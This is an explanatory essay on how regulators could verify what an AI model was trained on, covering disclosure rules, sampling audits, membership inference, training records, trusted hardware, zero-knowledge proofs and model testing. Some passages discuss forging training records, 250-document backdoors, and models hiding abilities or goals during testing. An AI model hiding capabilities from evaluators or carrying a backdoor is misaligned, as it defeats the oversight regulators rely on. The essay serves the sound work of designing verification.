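*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules like these with nutrition labels on food and identifies three fallacies behind them. The first is that the disclosures a law requires will achieve its stated goal. For example, a statement that a dataset contains personal data does little to help someone find out whether a developer used theirs. They would need a way to check whether the dataset contains a particular document. The paper calls this mismatch between disclosures and goals the specification gap, and recommends working out which disclosures a goal requires before writing the rule.

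Their examples mainly concern privacy and copyright, but the point applies equally to danger. To find models that have learned how to make a pathogen spread, officials need to know what hazardous text remains in the dataset and the filter's error rates, or they need a direct test of the model. A more precise token count would not help them identify these models.

Disclosure also does not necessarily change behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite research in which most people found mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful, and a warning that companies can use transparency to create an illusion of change. A user would probably do nothing differently after learning that a model had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. Disclosure to a regulator is more likely to matter if particular answers have consequences. For example, if a developer reports that a large amount of hazardous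 text remains in the dataset, outside virologists would have to test the model before release.

Finally, a legal duty to report does not guarantee that companies will report accurately. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on training-data summaries since August 2026, and it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

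Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 checks to grade the summaries on six qualities: clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and ease of understanding. The largest group, 54 checks, covers general information such as the provider, the model and the size of the data. Another 28 cover synthetic and other data, and 17 cover processing. When they wrote the paper in early 2026, none of the major providers that had released updated models had published a summary.

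The method lets officials compare providers and spot vague or missing answers, which is useful when companies may fill in the form in bad faith. But the checks cover only what the template asks for, so a summary could earn a high grade without any information about hazardous biology. Correctness is also much harder to grade than clarity, because the grader sees the developer's description rather than the data.

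## Whether claims about training data can be verified

To find out whether a developer's summary is correct, an official has to check it against the data, the training run or the finished model. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model on a corpus of 10 billion documents (about 10 trillion tokens), that it used no other data, and that the corpus contains no hazardous virology. This statement makes three separate claims:

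1. The developer trained the model on this corpus.
2. The developer trained the model on nothing else.
3. The corpus has the stated property.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, the corpus could be free of hazardous virology even if the developer secretly trained on a second collection full of it. The table shows which claims each method can support.

| Method | Trained on this corpus | Trained on nothing else | Corpus has the property | Access needed |
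|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No | No | Yes, within limits | The data |
| Membership inference | Weakly | No | No | The model's token probabilities |
| Checking training records | Yes | Partly | No | Usually data, code and checkpoints |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | For the recorded run | If the filter also runs on it | Special chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | For the proven run | If software can compute it | Short fingerprints and the proof |
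| Capability tests | No | No | Indirectly | The model |

### Inspecting the data

The most direct way to check a property of the corpus is to let an auditor examine it. Software can scan every document, so the auditor doesn't have to read them all. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their corpus using less than 1 percent of the compute used in training, so a scan of that kind is practical. But a scan finds only what its classifier can detect. To estimate how much it missed, people have to read a random sample of the documents it didn't flag.

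If a share p of the documents is hazardous, the chance that n random documents include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If the readers go through 600,000 random documents and find nothing hazardous, they can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 5 documents in a million are hazardous. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that still allows about 50,000 hazardous ones. At one minute per document, the reading would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. In the poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Ruling out that many would take a sample of 120 million documents and about a thousand years of reading.

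The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every hazardous document they see. If they recognise only half, the same clean sample is consistent with up to 100,000 hazardous documents instead of 50,000.

Searching for particular text is quicker but easy to evade. Shen and colleagues discuss a US court ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use. A non-technical inspector might search for exact strings of words, which would miss paraphrases, translations and even copies with typing errors.

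Inspection also requires staff and persistence. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped checking labels this way. Government agencies have far fewer experts on AI than on food.

Even a perfect inspection covers only the files the developer hands over. It can't show that the developer trained the model on those files, or that the developer used no others.

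### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data without access to that data. It relies on a model's tendency to predict text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't. The auditor needs the probability the model gives each token, which the developer of a closed model would have to supply.

Researchers usually measure these tests by their AUC, the probability that a test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

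*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods of detecting training data on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These models' training data is public, so the researchers knew which texts it included. The best methods had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary compression. It did worse on pretraining data, where its AUC rose from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.61 for the largest. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text.

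Shi and colleagues matched the two groups of text in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. When they used groups that did not match, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42. Several earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones, so their tests may have partly detected the age of the text.

An auditor who can afford to train other models for comparison can run a stronger test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each text, some of the comparison models had trained on it and some had not. They checked which group's loss on the text was closer to the target model's. With 128 comparison models for each target,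 the AUC was below 0.7 for every model trained for one epoch on the compute-optimal number of tokens, and 0.553 for the largest of them.

This approach is far too expensive for a leading commercial model, since each comparison model would cost about as much to train as the target. It also shows that poor design isn't the only reason cheaper tests are weak. A text that appears once in training, among billions of others, leaves little trace in the model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, a 2026 paper, adds that near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. A text from outside the corpus may share long passages with documents in it, and a lightly edited training document no longer matches the original.

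Repetition in training makes a text easier for a membership test to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two epochs on half the data instead of one epoch on all of it, the test's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A test is therefore more likely to find a hazardous manual that appeared many times in training than one that appeared once.

An auditor could run such a test on a collection of known hazardous papers. Many weak but consistent signals might together provide good evidence that the developer trained on the collection, if the auditor had closely matched papers from outside the training data for comparison. A negative result would be only weak evidence that the developer left the collection out. The auditor can test only texts they already have.

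### Checking the records of a training run

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, during a long training run. An auditor can use them to check whether the claimed data could have produced the finished model. In an early scheme called proof-of-learning, the auditor repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Researchers later found ways to forge records that pass this check for less than the cost of honest training, according to *SciCheck* (2026).

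Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a stricter procedure with three parts.

Before training, the developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. This hash determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later claimed to have used a different dataset, the checkpoints would not fit the order determined by that dataset's hash.

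After training, the auditor looks for signs that the model had just seen the data listed before each checkpoint. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so their loss on it should be unusually low:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the listed text

If the developer skipped much of the listed data, too many of the listed passages will look like held-out text.

Finally, the auditor repeats any suspicious stretch of training. The result won't match the saved checkpoint exactly, because hardware introduces tiny random differences, but it should be close.

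Testing 1 percent of the data adds about 1.3 percent to the compute used for training, not counting the repeated stretches of training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or two thirds of the compute Meta used to train the 8B model. The researchers tested the procedure on a model with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. They could detect when a developer had left out even a small part of the claimed data.

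Detecting extra data is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added code equal to 5 percent of the data in one of 18 stretches of training. The memorisation test missed it. But the parameters changed by an unusual amount during that stretch, and repeating the stretch revealed the difference. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and that their procedure can't detect backdoors planted with small amounts of data. The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance.

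*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addressed the problem of extra data by recording every update to the parameters. For each update, software on the developer's computers records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It adds these to a signed chain, so nobody can later change one entry without breaking the rest. It also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the listed data produced the recorded change.

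When 1 percent of updates were repeated, this method detected both added and missing data much more reliably than the 2023 procedure. The researchers tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and in their main tests it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but the method detected every altered version they reported.

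How well repeating 1 percent of training updates exposes a cheating developer depends on how many updates the hidden documents affect. If they affect 250 updates, the chance that none of those is repeated is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If they affect only one, the chance is 99 percent, although a model may not retain much from a single update.

The method also requires trusting the recording software, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge its output or extract its secret keys. That assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, one of their intended uses, but a government checking a rival's military model would probably want stronger protection.

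Confidentiality and storage also make verification harder. Choi and colleagues' auditor needs the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that each checkpoint may take up terabytes, and the developer would have to keep them until an inspection.

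### Attestation by trusted hardware

Special hardware, rather than software that the developer controls, could produce the training record. Some chips have a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip computes hashes of the program and data loaded there and signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can check the signature on this attestation to confirm that a particular program ran on particular data, without seeing either one.

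If the program was the training code, the attestation supports the claim that the developer trained on the dataset. If the filter also ran in the protected area, a second attestation could show that the developer applied it to the same dataset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such hardware could report the compute, data and training techniques a developer used, while protecting its trade secrets.

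The extra computation could be small, but the hardware is a large obstacle. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering among the unsolved problems. A chip's owner can open it, measure its power use or interfere with its electricity supply, and a government would have far more resources for this than an ordinary hacker. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips made for verification would take six to ten years. They also doubt that countries would base an agreement on secret designs from a few companies.

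How much an attestation shows depends on the program it covers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that trusted hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used or whether the training followed the rules. The paper recommends combining the hardware with records of where the data came from and mathematical proofs of the training steps.

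### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing the data it used. With such a proof, an auditor wouldn't have to see the corpus or the model's parameters, or trust the developer's hardware.

The developer first commits to a dataset. It hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short value, called a Merkle root, remains. Publishing this value fixes the dataset without revealing it. The developer can later show that one document belongs to a corpus of 10 billion documents by supplying about 34 hashes. To prove that it trained on the dataset, the developer must also show that every update to the parameters followed from the committed data and the declared training method.

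Proving every update takes a great deal of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove a single update to an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, even for such a small network, proving 18,000 updates, the number in Choi and colleagues' main experiment, would take half a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

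Fine-tuning is easier to verify because a developer can train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Akgül and colleagues used this approach to prove that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a committed dataset and a declared training method. Each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove if the developer proved them one after another. The step proofs combine into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

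The system can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how many examples come from one source. The dataset commitment includes source labels and running totals, and the proof fails if a total exceeds its limit. This helps with rules that software can check by counting. The proof uses simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 percent.

Such a proof supports the claim that the developer used the dataset, and nothing else, in the fine-tuning run. But it doesn't cover the pretraining of the model the developer started from. If that model had already learned a lot of virology, the fine-tuned model could retain it, however harmless the fine-tuning data was.

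Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can extend proofs to the pretraining of the largest models. In their design, the developer commits to the data, starting parameters and training method in advance, and publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout the run. Separate devices record the traffic between computers, so the developer can't simply invent the results. An auditor then picks random steps for the developer to prove. The researchers estimate that these changes would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the hardware give exactly the same result each time a step is repeated. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs.

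Nobody has built this system. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres, so it would leave out much of what leading developers do today. The research plan is plausible, but regulators can't rely on having the system soon.

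### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A developer can show that a document was in its dataset by pointing to that document. To show that no hazardous document was in the training data, it has to account for all the data from every stage of training, because a single undisclosed fine-tuning run could make the claim false.

Good records solve part of this problem. If every update from the starting parameters to the released model has a valid record, the developer could not have trained the model on undeclared data. The auditor must also confirm that the model people use is the one the records end with. Otherwise, a developer could submit a fully recorded model for inspection and release a different one.

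Records also cover only the runs that the developer reports. The developer might secretly train a second model and use it to write text for the first, which could pass on some of the second model's skills. To rule this out, the auditor would have to know what else the developer's computers were doing. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show that a data centre isn't training a leading model without revealing what it is doing instead. The method relies on the fact that answering users' requests can naturally be split into separate compartments, but training a leading model can't. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that record network traffic, random samples of which are checked on computers with no outside connection. Either approach would require the auditor to know where all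 the relevant data centres are.

Testing the finished model can't settle the question either. A model may have trained on a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract the text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which models produced passages word for word without having trained on them, apparently by combining fragments of other texts. Even an exact quotation is therefore imperfect evidence that the developer used a particular document.

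Checking for exact matches can also miss content that a model learned in another form. A developer that trained on a translation or a detailed summary of a paper could correctly prove that the paper itself was not in its dataset, but the model might still have learned everything that worried the auditor.

### Who decides what is hazardous

A computer can check whether a document has a particular hash or comes from a particular website, but it can check whether a document is hazardous only if someone turns that judgement into a rule, a classifier or a list of labels. A proof about the data then has the same errors as the classifier or labels it relies on.

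A valid proof that a developer's classifier approved every document in the corpus doesn't show that the corpus is free of hazardous text, because the classifier may have missed some. The developer could have chosen a poor classifier on purpose, or mistakenly trusted one that does well only on test documents, as Chen and colleagues' best classifier did.

Experts could instead judge the documents. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no zero-knowledge method can work for all computations that depend on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement or a physical experiment. Their proof uses a standard mathematical model of cryptography. The result does not apply if the outside source adds a cryptographic signature to each answer.

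A regulator could have a panel of virologists review documents and sign each decision. The developer could then prove that every document flagged by an agreed classifier had a signed approval. This would show that the developer had followed the panel's decisions, but the panel could still be wrong. Its members would also have to read the flagged documents, which raises problems of cost and confidentiality, though for fewer documents than the whole corpus.

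It would probably be most useful for the regulator to choose the classifier and measure its errors on real documents. Developers could then prove that they had applied it. They might try to adjust hazardous text until it passed, so the regulator would need to keep part of its test secret or update the classifier regularly.

### Testing the model instead

An official who can't verify the training data can test how well the model answers questions. If a developer states that it removed hazardous virology, but the model answers specialist questions on that subject well, the official has good reason to investigate. The filter may have missed important documents, or the developer may have used undeclared data. There are also innocent explanations. For example, the answers may be derivable from general biology.

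A low score is weaker evidence, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a post-training safeguard can lower the score as much as filtering does. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the score alone which method the developer used. An evaluator with access to the parameters could learn more by fine-tuning a copy of the model on some virology text and measuring how quickly the ability appears, since it takes much longer to appear in filtered models.

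Zero-knowledge proofs are much more practical for verifying a model's test results than for verifying its training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't switch to a weaker model after seeing the test. The developer then proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the parameters.

The researchers estimate that a proof for a 512-token test would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They measured the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, so the time for a complete proof is less certain. The proof would show how well the model predicts virology papers, for example, but not which papers it trained on.

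Some researchers think governments already rely too heavily on tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on AI. They found that many call for evidence that a model has no hidden goals or that its most dangerous abilities stay within limits, while outside evaluators can usually observe only what the model does in tests. They mainly argue that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model that doesn't have it, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

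Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are good evidence that a model has an ability when the model shows it, and often adequate for establishing narrow limits on what it can do. They want laws to state how much weight test results can carry, and they want evaluators to have access to a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are not yet mature enough to provide the evidence that tests cannot.

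Their argument is stronger for hidden behaviour than for knowledge. An evaluator who suspects a model is hiding its knowledge of virology knows which subject to test, and can fine-tune the model to bring that knowledge out. An evaluator looking for a backdoor doesn't know the phrase that activates it, and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 quadrillion phrases of just three tokens.
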